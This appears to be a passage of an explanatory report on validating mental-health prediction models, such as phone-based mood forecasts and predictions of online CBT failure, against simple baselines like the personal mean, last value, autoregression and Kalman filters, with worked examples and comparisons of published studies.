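# Validating clinical prediction models against simple baselines before they guide mental-health treatment

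## What prediction models do in digital mental-health care, and what a baseline is

Digital mental-health services deliver questionnaires, exercises and whole courses of therapy through phones and websites. Researchers use patients' answers to build clinical prediction models, which are statistical or machine-learning procedures that estimate something not yet known about a patient, such as tomorrow's mood or the severity of depression at the end of treatment. Validating a model means measuring how good its estimates are on data that wasn't used to build it. Part of validation is comparing the model with simple forecasts, because a large and complicated model can be less accurate than predicting that a patient will feel tomorrow much as they usually do.

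Services use these models mainly in two ways. Some models forecast a patient's state over the next hours or days from short phone questionnaires. Others predict, a few weeks into online therapy, whether the treatment will fail. The two uses differ so much in their data, time scale and consequences of a mistake that a test designed for one can mislead when applied to the other.

Both uses start from self-report scales. The simplest scale is a single item. In *Forecasting stress transitions using ecological momentary assessment data and machine learning* (Van der Linden, Burychka and colleagues, 2026), people in eight European countries rated the sentence "At the moment I feel stressed" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). A questionnaire adds several items into a total. The MADRS-S, a depression questionnaire widely used in Swedish clinics, has nine items scored from 0 to 6, so its total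 runs from 0 to 54. A prediction error of two points is a third of the stress item's range and less than a twentieth of the MADRS-S total's range.

### Forecasting the next hours or days

Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) means asking people about their current state in daily life, usually through phone prompts several times a day. In three 40-day trials, Fechtelpeter, Rauschenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational network models for forecasting and control of mental health trajectories*, collected 15 well-being items, each rated from 1 to 7. The phone prompted participants eight times a day for the first ten days and six times a day after that, for up to 260 sets of answers per person. The models used these answers and a record of which exercises the app had delivered and when to forecast the next seven sets of answers, about one day's worth.

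The app in these trials chose among eight short exercises, such as counting one's breath or keeping a journal of joyful moments, and could also offer none. It picked the exercise at random half the time and used a selection algorithm the other half. If a model wrongly predicts how a patient will respond, such an app can choose a less helpful exercise.

Van der Linden and colleagues set a narrower task. They took moments when a person's stress was at or below that person's own median for the past seven days, and predicted whether it would be above the median at the next prompt, usually a few hours later. A predicted rise is meant to trigger support, although the study sent none. If the model misses a rise, the patient gets no support when their stress increases. If it predicts a rise that doesn't happen, the patient gets an unnecessary notification. Either mistake is small and can be corrected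 at the next prompt, but an app can repeat it several times a day, and patients who get many unnecessary notifications may stop reading them.

### Predicting whether a course of online therapy will fail

Internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (ICBT) teaches cognitive behavioural techniques through online modules with exercises and homework, usually with written support from a therapist. Much of the prediction research comes from the Internet Psychiatry Clinic in Stockholm, where a course lasts 12 weeks and patients fill in a symptom questionnaire every week. *Methodological choices and clinical usefulness for machine learning predictions of outcome* (Hentati Isacsson, Ben Abdesslem and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 6,695 of the clinic's patients, treated for depression, panic disorder or social anxiety disorder. The smallest set of inputs contained weekly symptom scores,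 age and gender. Larger sets added logged activity, such as the number of messages a patient had sent, and information from homework reports.

The output was the symptom score expected after the twelfth week, which the team classified as a success or a failure. A predicted score counted as a success if it was below the questionnaire's cut-off for remission (11 on the MADRS-S) or at least 50% lower than the pre-treatment score. A patient who starts at 30 therefore needs a predicted score of 15 or less, while one who starts at 18 counts as a success at 10, a fall of only 44%. The team made week four its main prediction point. Later predictions are more accurate but leave the therapist less time to change anything.

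In ICBT, the therapist acts on the prediction. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows the therapist one of four colours for each patient. Green means likely success, light red likely failure, dark red very likely failure, and yellow a prediction too uncertain to use. Every patient is yellow for the first two weeks. Therapists spend about 15 minutes a week on a yellow patient, as in ordinary treatment, and about 10 on a green one, with shorter replies. If a patient is dark red, the therapist must contact them quickly, normally for a structured telephone interview, and adapt the treatment, unless the therapist and supervisor agree to overrule the colour.

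A wrong green is worse for the patient than a wrong red. Someone whose treatment is not working gets less attention than they would have had without the tool, and their treatment time runs out. A wrong red mainly takes up therapist time and somewhat disrupts a plan that was working. Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2022) describe the same trade-off for ICBT against insomnia in *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure*. They argue that treating every patient as at risk would probably improve outcomes but that no service has the resources for it, while a missed failure can mean longer treatment and more expense later.

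### Training error and held-out error

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters until its errors on the training data are small. The error on those same data, called the training error, is too optimistic because the parameters fit chance features of the data as well as lasting patterns. In the extreme case, a model that only stores every answer in the training data has zero training error but cannot predict new outcomes. *Putting Psychology to the Test* gives a real example from a sunk-cost experiment that researchers ran at many sites. At many of those sites, the share of variance explained differed widely between the data used for fitting and the data left out of it.

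Held-out data are data that researchers use only to measure error, never to fit or tune a model. A fair comparison with simple forecasts requires them. A flexible model can adapt to chance patterns in the training data, while an average can barely do so because it involves estimating only one number. Comparing the two on training data therefore favours the flexible model, whether or not it has learned anything useful.

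### The error measures

In this invented example, a patient's earlier mood answers averaged 4. The first column below shows the next five answers, which were held out from fitting.

| Actual answer | Model's forecast | Size of model's error | Size of error if the forecast is always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the prediction errors, in points on the scale. For the model, it is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.0.

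Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root: √((0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 5) = √1.4 ≈ 1.18. It is also in scale points, but one large miss counts more than several small ones. RMSE suits a service where occasional large errors are more of a concern than frequent small ones.

R-squared (R²) compares the model's mean squared error with that of always forecasting the average. In the table, the constant forecast of 4 has a mean squared error of (0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 2.0, so R² = 1 − 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.30, and the model's squared error is 30% lower than the constant forecast's. An ordinary least-squares regression cannot have a negative R² on its own training data, because it minimizes squared error and always forecasting the average is one of the possible fits, but it can on held-out data. A model with a mean squared error of 2.5 on the same five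 answers would have R² = 1 − 2.5 / 2.0 = −0.25, so the service would have done better to forecast the average every time. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R^2*, define R² on new data as a comparison between two prediction models, with a maximum of 1 and no lower limit. They also account for error in estimating the average. If the average comes from n observations, its expected squared error on a new one is (n + 1)/n times the variance, or 5% more than the variance when n is 20.

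Yes-or-no predictions need other measures. Accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right, is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the stress study, the best model was right 74% of the time. A rule that never predicted a rise in stress was right 81% of the time because rises were uncommon, but it would never have triggered any support.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the shares of failures and successes that the model correctly identifies. The insomnia classifier that Forsell and colleagues examined correctly identified 32 of 66 failures and 115 of 133 successes, so its balanced accuracy is (32/66 + 115/133) / 2 ≈ 67%. (The formula printed in their paper averages two other proportions and would give about 71%, but the 67% they report fits the usual definition.) Predicting success for every patient would also have a plain accuracy of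 67% (133 of 199), but its balanced accuracy would be (0 + 1) / 2 = 50%. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which measure each paper reports.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, applies to models that give each patient a risk rather than a yes-or-no prediction. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each made up of one failure and one success, in which the model gave the failure the higher risk, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two failures had predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4 and three successes had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the model ranked five of the six pairs correctly, and the AUC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

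The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by predicted risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, though a clinician who believed the new figures would treat nobody. They add that no AUC value shows that a model is useful. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two error rates, although in medicine a missed case and a false alarm are almost never equally harmful. ICBT studies still report it, so readers need to know what conclusions it can support.

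### Why an error needs a reference baseline

A model with an MAE of 0.8 points on a 7-point mood item, again an invented figure, can be better or worse than a simple baseline, depending on the patients. In a clinic where patients' moods swing widely, forecasting each patient's own average might give an MAE of 1.6 points, so the model halves the error. In a second clinic, where moods are steady, the same simple forecast might have an MAE of only 0.5 points. The model's error is 60% larger than that, so the second clinic should not use it.

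The simple forecast in this example is a reference baseline, a forecast that a model must beat to be worth using. A model's published error can be interpreted properly only alongside the baseline's error. The systematic review *Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression* lists a study of 65 people in which a model forecast a two-question depression score. For the end of the same day, the model's MAE was 0.801 and the baseline's was 1.062. For the next day, they were 1.349 and 1.539. The model's improvement over the baseline fell from about 25% to about 12%, which readers could not work out from the model's errors alone.

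Some performance measures have a weak baseline built in. R² compares the model with predicting the average outcome for every patient. A rule that treats all patients alike would score 50% on balanced accuracy and 0.5 on AUC. A model that beats these baselines has extracted some information from the data, but it may still predict no better than someone who looks only at the patient's latest questionnaire.

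### Two meanings of "baseline"

Clinical researchers also use "baseline" for measurements taken before treatment begins, and a single paper can use the word in both senses. *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Kravchenko, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2026) uses "baseline prediction" to mean prediction from information available before therapy, and later compares its prediction errors with those of a "mean-only baseline". Hentati Isacsson and colleagues use "baseline models" for models restricted to data from before treatment. They call a comparison model a "benchmark", and use the same word for the level of accuracy they regard as clinically useful.

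A claim that a model "beats baseline" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that four weeks of symptom scores predict the outcome better than intake data, which is unsurprising. It may also mean that a complicated model predicts better than a simple one given the same four weeks of scores. Only the second result is evidence for the complicated model. In this report, "reference baseline" means the comparison forecast, and "pre-treatment score" means a symptom measurement taken before therapy.

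One simple baseline predicts that a patient's score after treatment will be the same as their score before it. For ICBT, this baseline is far too easy to beat because patients generally improve. In the sample that Kravchenko and colleagues studied, the average symptom score fell from 47 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100, so predicting no change would have missed by at least 19 points on average.

The choice of baseline also depends on what data the service has when it makes the prediction. After a week of EMA, a patient has already answered the item the model forecasts dozens of times, so the average of those answers or the latest one is a natural baseline. A patient in week four of ICBT has symptom scores but no earlier end-of-treatment result, so a serious baseline has to use data from former patients to relate scores in the first weeks to scores at the end.

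## Building the reference baselines: means, last value, regression and dynamic linear models

The simplest forecast of a patient's next answer is the same number for everyone. Stronger baselines add the patient's own average, the latest answer, the patient's answers to other items and, finally, an allowance for noise in the answers. Outperforming a baseline is more informative when the baseline uses more of this information. In the formulas below, yₜ is a patient's answer at prompt t, and ŷₜ₊ₕ is the forecast of the answer h prompts later.

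### The population mean and the personal mean

The population mean baseline predicts the same value for every patient, the average of all patients in the training data. It needs no answers from the patient, so a service can use it on the first day. A model that beats it may have learned only that some patients generally feel worse than others.

The personal mean gives each patient the average of their own earlier answers:

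ŷₜ₊ₕ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₜ) / t

The personal mean needs at least a few answers from the patient, and it often predicts far better than the population mean. Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, asked 133 adults about their feelings five times a day for two weeks. On held-out answers, the personal mean alone had an R² of 40% for negative feelings and 36% for positive ones. A model can therefore have a respectable R² without predicting any change in anyone's mood. A model that beats the personal mean can predict some of the times when a patient will feel better or worse than usual.

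The average must include only answers from before the forecast. Fechtelpeter and colleagues ensured this by recalculating each participant's mean for every test day.

A study that reports mean absolute error (MAE) should also include each patient's median as a baseline, because the median minimizes absolute error, whereas the mean minimizes squared error. The difference can be large for symptoms that are usually absent. If a patient's answers are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, always forecasting the mean of 2 gives an MAE of 1.6 on those answers, compared with 1.0 for the median of 1.

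### The last-value forecast and when it beats the mean

The last-value forecast, also called persistence, repeats the latest answer: ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ. It needs only one past answer. Whether it beats the personal mean depends on how strongly successive answers correlate.

Suppose a patient's answers are stationary, meaning that their average, variance and correlations stay the same over time. Let the average be m, the variance 1 and the correlation between one answer and the next r. Forecasting m every time has an expected squared error of 1, the variance. The error of the last-value forecast is the difference between two successive answers, so its expected squared error is 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r). The last-value forecast is therefore more accurate than the mean only when r is above 0.5.

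A third forecast goes part of the way from the average to the latest answer:

ŷₜ₊₁ = m + a(yₜ − m)

Setting a = 0 gives the personal mean, and a = 1 gives the last value. The expected squared error is 1 − 2ar + a², which is smallest when a = r, where it equals 1 − r². The forecast with a = r is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). If a patient's average mood is 5, today's answer is 3 and r is 0.5, it predicts 4 for tomorrow.

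| Correlation r | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of the last value | Squared error of AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

At r = 0.3 the last value predicts 40% worse than the mean, and at r = 0.8 it predicts 60% better. AR(1) beats both in every row but requires estimating one more parameter. Noise in the answers lowers r, which favours the mean.

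Weather forecasters worked out decades ago that a weighted average of the mean and the last value is a stronger baseline than either alone. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, noted that this result was already more than 30 years old and had hardly affected how forecasters chose their baselines. The choice matters because a model's skill score, the share of the baseline's error that it removes, is lower against the combination. If r is 0.5 and a model has a squared error of 0.72, its skill score is 28% against either the mean or the last value, but 1 − 0.72/0.75, or 4%, against AR(1). Fechtelpeter and colleagues compared their models with both the last value and the personal mean, but not with a weighted average of the two for each item. Any similar study could add that comparison with little extra work.

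### Forecasting several steps ahead

In a first-order autoregression, answers h steps apart have correlation rʰ. Replacing r with rʰ in the formulas gives the errors for forecasts h steps ahead, which are still 1 for the mean, 2(1 − rʰ) for the last value and 1 − r²ʰ for AR(1). The next table uses r = 0.8.

| Steps ahead | Correlation | Mean | Last value | AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
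| 2 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The last value predicts much better than the mean at the first step, but worse from the fourth step onward. Its squared error eventually approaches 2, so its root mean squared error approaches √2 times that of the mean. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) describes the same pattern in weather forecasts, and counts a forecast as useful only if it beats both the average and persistence.

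This affects apps that plan a day at a time. If an app forecasts the next seven prompts at once and r is 0.8, the last value's squared error averages 1.10 across those prompts, which is higher than the personal mean's. A study that tested only the next prompt would find that the last value had the lower error.

The correlation between real answers may not follow rʰ. It may drop overnight and rise again at the same hour the next day. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) estimates the correlation at each time lag directly and uses it as the weight on the latest value. The same method works for mood, with a separate correlation for each prompt ahead.

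### Linear regression

Linear regression can use anything the service knows when it makes the forecast:

ŷₜ₊₁ = c + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + …

The inputs u might be earlier answers, the time of day, last night's sleep or the exercise the app has just delivered. Ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients c, b₁, b₂ and so on.

The strength of a regression baseline depends on its inputs. The regression in the study by Fechtelpeter and colleagues used only the delivered exercises as inputs. Earlier answers affected only its intercept, so it could not use the fact that a bad morning often precedes a bad afternoon. Beating such a regression may show only that the latest answer is informative. A regression that also includes the latest answers is a harder test, and a model that beats it has captured useful information about how the inputs combine.

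More inputs can also make a regression worse. Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016), in *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, predicted the daily mood of 27 students over six weeks. One baseline was a regression on mood over the previous two days, with three coefficients per student. The main models used stepwise selection to choose predictors from 53 variables, including calls, messages, screen time, app use and the same two earlier moods. The researchers limited each model to one predictor per five days of data, or about eight. The main models still predicted mood significantly worse than both the two-day regression and each student's mean mood. With 53 candidates and about 40 days, some variables will track mood by chance, and stepwise selection tends to pick them.

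### Vector autoregression with a ridge penalty

A vector autoregression of order one, or VAR(1), forecasts every item from all the items at the previous prompt:

yₜ₊₁ = c + A yₜ + B uₜ + error

Here yₜ lists all the patient's answers at prompt t, and uₜ records which exercise the app delivered. The matrix A contains one coefficient for each pair of items. For example, the coefficient in the mood row and stress column is the change in forecast mood for each extra point of stress now. *Modeling qualitative between-person heterogeneity in time series* describes VAR as the most popular model of how people's states change over time, so readers in the field will expect it among the baselines.

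With 15 items, the matrix A has 15 × 15 = 225 coefficients for each patient. The VAR(1) that Fechtelpeter and colleagues fitted also has 120 coefficients for the effects of eight exercises on the 15 items, and 15 intercepts, for a total of 360 parameters, or 24 per item. After ten days with eight prompts a day, a patient who answered every prompt would have provided 79 pairs of successive answers from which to estimate each item's 24 parameters. Separate AR(1) models for the 15 items have only 30 parameters in total.

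*Choosing between AR(1) and VAR(1) models in typical psychological applications* (Dablander, Ryan and Haslbeck, 2020) tested how much data VAR needs to outperform separate AR models. The study drew 7,400 artificial VAR models with six items, based on real mood data, and generated 100 series from each. Although VAR was always the true model, separate AR models estimated the coefficients more accurately until the series reached a median length of 89 prompts. This length was shorter when the items strongly affected one another and longer when they did not. The paper also shows that the length at which VAR begins to forecast better can differ from the length at which it begins to estimate coefficients better. It describes an earlier analysis of three real data sets by Bulteel and colleagues, in which separate AR models forecast better than VAR when each person had their own model. When the models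 shared information across people, the two were about equally accurate. A validation should therefore include AR(1) for each item and, if possible, a VAR that shares information across patients.

A ridge penalty makes a large VAR less prone to fit chance patterns. Instead of minimizing the squared error alone, the fit minimizes

squared error + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink toward zero, and if the penalty covers both A and B, the forecast approaches the personal mean. Researchers choose λ by trying several values on data kept out of the fit.

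Comparing a ridge VAR with the personal mean is a simple way to check the baseline. A large enough λ turns the VAR into the personal mean, so a well-tuned ridge VAR should seldom do much worse. It did do worse in both test samples of Fechtelpeter and colleagues, which suggests that the penalty was too weak for those patients or did not cover every coefficient that needed it. If a nonlinear model beats such a VAR, that is weak evidence that nonlinearity helps.

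VAR(1) also assumes equal time between answers, as *Clustering Vector Autoregressive Models* points out, and the overnight gap between phone prompts violates this assumption. The violation may matter less than it seems. In *A comparison of continuous and discrete time modeling of affective processes* (Loossens, Tuerlinckx and Verdonck, 2021), VAR(1) predicted most of the series better than a model that accounts for the actual time gaps.

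### Dynamic linear models and the Kalman filter

The baselines so far treat an answer as if it were the patient's mood itself. A dynamic linear model separates the two. It assumes a hidden state that changes over time, and answers that measure this state with noise. For a single item, one useful version is:

yₜ = m + xₜ + vₜ (observation equation)

xₜ = b xₜ₋₁ + wₜ (state equation)

The state xₜ is how far the patient's real mood is from their usual level m, and b, between 0 and 1, is the share of that distance that remains at the next step. The measurement noise vₜ has variance R, and the random change in mood wₜ has variance Q. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series Analysis* (Laine, 2019) gives the general form, in which the state and the answers are lists of numbers and the coefficients are matrices.

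The Kalman filter estimates the state by repeating two steps at every prompt. It keeps an estimate of the state and a variance P that measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

1. Prediction: multiply the previous estimate by b. The new variance is b²P + Q. The forecast of the answer is m plus the predicted state.
2. Update: when the answer arrives, calculate the gain K = (predicted variance) / (predicted variance + R). Add K times the forecast error to the predicted state, and multiply the predicted variance by 1 − K.

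The gain, K, is the weight on new information. If answers are very noisy, R is large and K is close to 0, so one unusual answer hardly moves the estimate. K is close to 1 when answers are nearly free of noise, and the filter then behaves like AR(1). After a missed prompt, the filter skips the update and predicts again. To forecast h steps ahead, it multiplies the current estimate by b to the power h and adds m.

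The usual way to choose b, Q and R is maximum likelihood, which means trying different values and keeping those under which the observed answers were most probable. The likelihood is easy to calculate because it depends only on the errors of the filter's one-step forecasts and their expected variances, which the filter also provides. Laine suggests starting the filter with a state of zero and a very large variance, so that the first answers quickly outweigh this initial guess.

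A few weeks of answers may be too little data to fit a dynamic linear model to one patient. *Idiographic Lapse Prediction With State Space Modeling* (Pulick, Curtin and Mintz, 2025) fitted one to each of 148 people recovering from alcohol use disorder, using their answers to nine daily questions and whether they drank. Each model's starting assumption was the spread of estimates from other participants, which counted for less as the patient's own data accumulated. Even so, with 15 days of data per patient, the models were worse than ordinary classifiers at predicting drinking over the next three or seven days, and they did better only with 30 days or more.

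Fitting can also fail. In the study by Fechtelpeter and colleagues, the Kalman filter did not converge for two of 48 participants in one sample and five of 51 in the other. If such patients are left out, the models are compared on different people. Setting a fallback in advance, such as predicting the patient's personal mean, avoids this.

A dynamic linear model is the closest linear counterpart to the main model in that study, a piecewise-linear recurrent neural network (PLRNN). Both have a hidden state and an observation equation, but the PLRNN adds a nonlinear term to the state equation. When both are well fitted to the same data, the evidence for nonlinearity is better if the PLRNN outperforms the dynamic linear model than if it outperforms a mean or a VAR.

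### All the forecasts on one ten-day series

A hypothetical patient rates their mood from 1 to 10 each evening. The first five ratings, 7, 7, 6, 5 and 5, are the training data. The next five are 4, 5, 7, 7 and 6. Each forecast is for one day ahead and can use all earlier ratings. The estimates from the training days stay fixed to keep the arithmetic short.

The population mean, taken from other patients, is 5. The personal mean is (7 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 6.

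For AR(1), the training answers differ from their mean of 6 by 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1. Multiplying each difference by the next and adding the products gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2. The sum of the squared differences is 4, so the estimate of r is 2/4 = 0.5. The forecast for day 6 is 6 + 0.5 × (5 − 6) = 5.5. With only one item, VAR(1) is the same model.

The input regression has one predictor, whether the patient did a breathing exercise the day before. Of the five training days, only day 2 followed an exercise, and the mood that day was 7. The average mood on the other four days was 5.75. The regression therefore forecasts 7 after an exercise and 5.75 otherwise. The patient did a second exercise on day 5, so the forecast for day 6 is 7.

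The dynamic linear model has m = 6, b = 0.8, R = 1 and Q = 0.68. These values are set by hand so that, with a starting state of 0 and a predicted variance of 1, the gain is 0.5 every day. After day 5 the estimated state is −0.66. The predicted state for day 6 is 0.8 × −0.66 = −0.52, so the forecast is 6 − 0.52 = 5.48. The answer is 4, an error of −1.48. Adding half of this error to the predicted state gives a new state of −0.52 − 0.74 = −1.26. Multiplying by 0.8 gives −1.01 and a forecast of 4.99 for day 7.

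| Day | Answer | Population mean | Personal mean | Last value | Input regression | AR(1) | Dynamic linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7.00 | 5.5 | 5.48 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.75 | 5.0 | 4.99 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 | 5.5 | 5.20 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.75 | 6.5 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.75 | 6.5 | 6.43 |
| Mean squared error | | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.55 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
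| Mean absolute error | | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The personal mean and the last value tie, as expected from the formulas when r = 0.5, and AR(1) beats both. The input regression does worst because it estimates the exercise's effect from a single evening. Five days are far too few to rank methods, but they show how the choice of baseline can change whether a model looks useful. A model with a mean squared error of 1.2 would beat five of the six forecasts but lose to AR(1).

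### Why one baseline is not enough

No single simple forecast is strongest for every patient and every horizon. If a study's only baseline is the last value, a model can look good when a patient's answers are weakly correlated over time, though it may just be forecasting something close to the patient's average. When answers are strongly correlated, a model can look good against the personal mean even though the latest answer would have forecast just as well. The two baselines can also perform almost equally well. *WELD* (2025), which covers an office team's emotions, reports that yesterday's value forecast the team's average better than every other model the study could fit, including two neural networks. That forecast's R² was still only 0.09, so it was barely better than always forecasting the mean.

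Murphy and Voyant et al. both recommend using the most accurate simple method as the reference. For a fair comparison, researchers should choose it on the tuning data and report the other baselines beside it. Choosing the strongest baseline after seeing the test results favors the baseline, because luck helps determine which one scores best, while choosing a weak baseline favors the model.

### Giving the baselines a fair chance

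A comparison can also mislead when the models have different inputs. If the main model uses sleep and activity data and the regression does not, the result may reflect the data rather than the model. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting under interventions, the plain regressions could not use past values of the quantity they forecast. Adding past values and other features, with little further tuning, raised their skill scores by 7 to 9 points. *WhatIf-Bench* selected these improved versions on the test data, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated, but a new model's whole reported advantage could easily be smaller than that.

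Tuning needs the same care. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), about neural networks for physical simulations, argues that comparing a carefully tuned new method with a barely tuned baseline proves little. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) cites several studies that found inconsistent tuning and biased choices of baselines in forecasting research. Fechtelpeter and colleagues handled this step well in one respect by tuning every model by grid search on their first sample and keeping those settings for the other two. However, a grid search can miss the best setting if its range is too narrow. If the best λ for a ridge VAR is the largest one tried, the search should continue to larger values.

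The baselines must also use the same training data as the main model. If the main model retrains every night, the personal mean and the regression coefficients need nightly updates too. If the main model learns from all patients, a VAR fitted to only one patient's answers is at a disadvantage unrelated to its linearity.

Preparing the data the same way for every model can still favour some of them. Fechtelpeter and colleagues smoothed the training answers, averaging each with those from the preceding four hours and giving recent ones more weight, but tested on unsmoothed answers. Smoothing makes neighbouring answers more alike: if prompts come two hours apart, the weights they used would give consecutive answers a correlation of about 0.35 even if the original answers were unrelated. An autoregression fitted to smoothed answers can therefore rely too much on the latest one. The nonlinear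 models had the same training data, but it is hard to know whether smoothing hurt them equally. Fitting the linear baselines to both smoothed and unsmoothed answers, and keeping the version that does better on the tuning data, would settle whether smoothing put them at a disadvantage.

The same team averaged ten separately trained networks for each forecast, and averaging usually reduces error. Combining simple forecasts can also help. In the solar data of Voyant and colleagues, a combination of five simple methods was one of the two most accurate forecasts. When the main model is an average, an average of baselines is a reasonable comparison.

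### What simple forecasts cannot do

The personal mean and the last value give the same forecast whatever the app does next, so they cannot help it choose between, for example, a breathing exercise and no exercise. Fechtelpeter and colleagues make this point in defence of more complex models, even though the last value did surprisingly well in their tests.

Regressions, VARs and dynamic linear models can include exercises as inputs and simulate their effects. In the VAR above, however, an exercise adds the same amount to the forecast regardless of how the patient feels. If breathing exercises have a larger estimated effect on mood than journaling, the model will always rank them first for that patient. Choosing an exercise to suit how the patient feels requires a nonlinear model or a regression with interaction terms, which let the effect of an exercise depend on the patient's current answers.

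A model that can simulate an effect may still simulate it inaccurately. Fechtelpeter and colleagues separately scored forecasts of the answers that came immediately after an exercise, and even the last value can serve as a baseline for these. Such a test can only check forecasts for the exercises that patients received, not for those that the app could have chosen at the same moment but did not.

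## Comparing each patient's forecasts with that patient's own average

How much a model's R² owes to patients' usual moods, and not to predicted changes, depends on how far patients differ from one another.

### How differences between patients raise R²

The total variance of many patients' answers to mood questions is the sum of between-patient and within-patient variance. Between-patient variance measures how much patients' averages differ from one another, and within-patient variance measures how much each patient's answers vary around that patient's average.

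Suppose the between-patient variance is 4 and the within-patient variance is 1. Forecasting the population mean for everyone gives a mean squared error of 5. Forecasting each patient's own mean reduces the error to 1, which gives an R² of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and a correlation with the answers of √0.8, or about 0.89. Despite these high figures, the forecasts can't help an app decide when to offer support, because each patient's forecast is the same every day.

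The table adds two invented models. Its last column is the skill score against the personal mean.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | R² | Share of the personal mean's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 5.0 | 0 | −400% |
| Personal mean | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.84 | 20% |
| Model B | 1.5 | 0.70 | −50% |

Model B's squared error is 50% larger than the personal mean's, although its R² of 0.70 would seem high if reported alone. Model A predicts a fifth of the variation within patients, which might be useful even though it raises R² only from 0.80 to 0.84.

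R² also depends on how much the patients differ from one another. If a clinic admits only patients of similar severity, the between-patient variance might be 0.5 instead of 4. With the same errors, Model A's R² would then be 1 − 0.8/1.5 = 0.47.

Yes-or-no forecasts have the same problem. If one patient is stressed on 90% of days and another on 10%, a model that gives both the same forecast every day is right half the time. One that always forecasts each patient's more common state is right 90% of the time, again without predicting any change.

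### User lift

DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) published what appears to be the first systematic study of this problem in mood prediction, *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*. They proposed a measure called user lift, which is the error of the personal baseline minus the error of the model, calculated separately for each patient. If the baseline misses a patient's answers by 0.9 points on average and the model misses them by 0.8, that patient's user lift is 0.1. A negative lift means the patient's own average would have been the better forecast.

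The team tested the idea on two public data sets that combine phone location records with daily ratings. They included only people who had at least 30 days with both a rating and at least 35 location readings. StudentLife followed students at an American university for a semester, and 15 of the 48 students with accessible data qualified. Friends and Family followed people connected with another American university, along with their families, and 31 of 116 qualified.

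The researchers used the location records to calculate measures such as the share of the day spent at home, the number of places visited, the area covered and how typical the day's movements were. They fitted several standard models to each participant's data and reported the one with the lowest error. Some models predicted whether a day was stressful or happy, and others predicted the rating itself. The personal baseline for the yes-or-no forecasts was the participant's most common state.

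| Data set and outcome | Error of personal baseline | Error of model | Average user lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stressed or not | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | 0.481 |
| Friends and Family, happy or not | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | 0.967 |
| Friends and Family, stressed or not | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | 0.240 |
| StudentLife, stress rating | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.988 |
| Friends and Family, happiness rating | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
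| Friends and Family, stress rating | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

The error is the percentage of days predicted wrongly for the yes-or-no forecasts and the root mean squared error (RMSE) for the ratings. No average lift was significantly above zero. The same models had clearly beaten the population baseline, so a paper that reported only that comparison could have presented them as a success.

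The p-values come from a permutation test on the participants' lifts. The usual version for a single group assumes that if the model is no better than the personal baseline, each participant's lift is equally likely to be positive or negative. It flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average lift is at least as high as the real one. For example, if five patients have lifts of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.12. Four of the 32 possible sign combinations give an average of 0.12 or more, so p = 4/32 = 0.125. Five patients are too few to establish a gain of this size.

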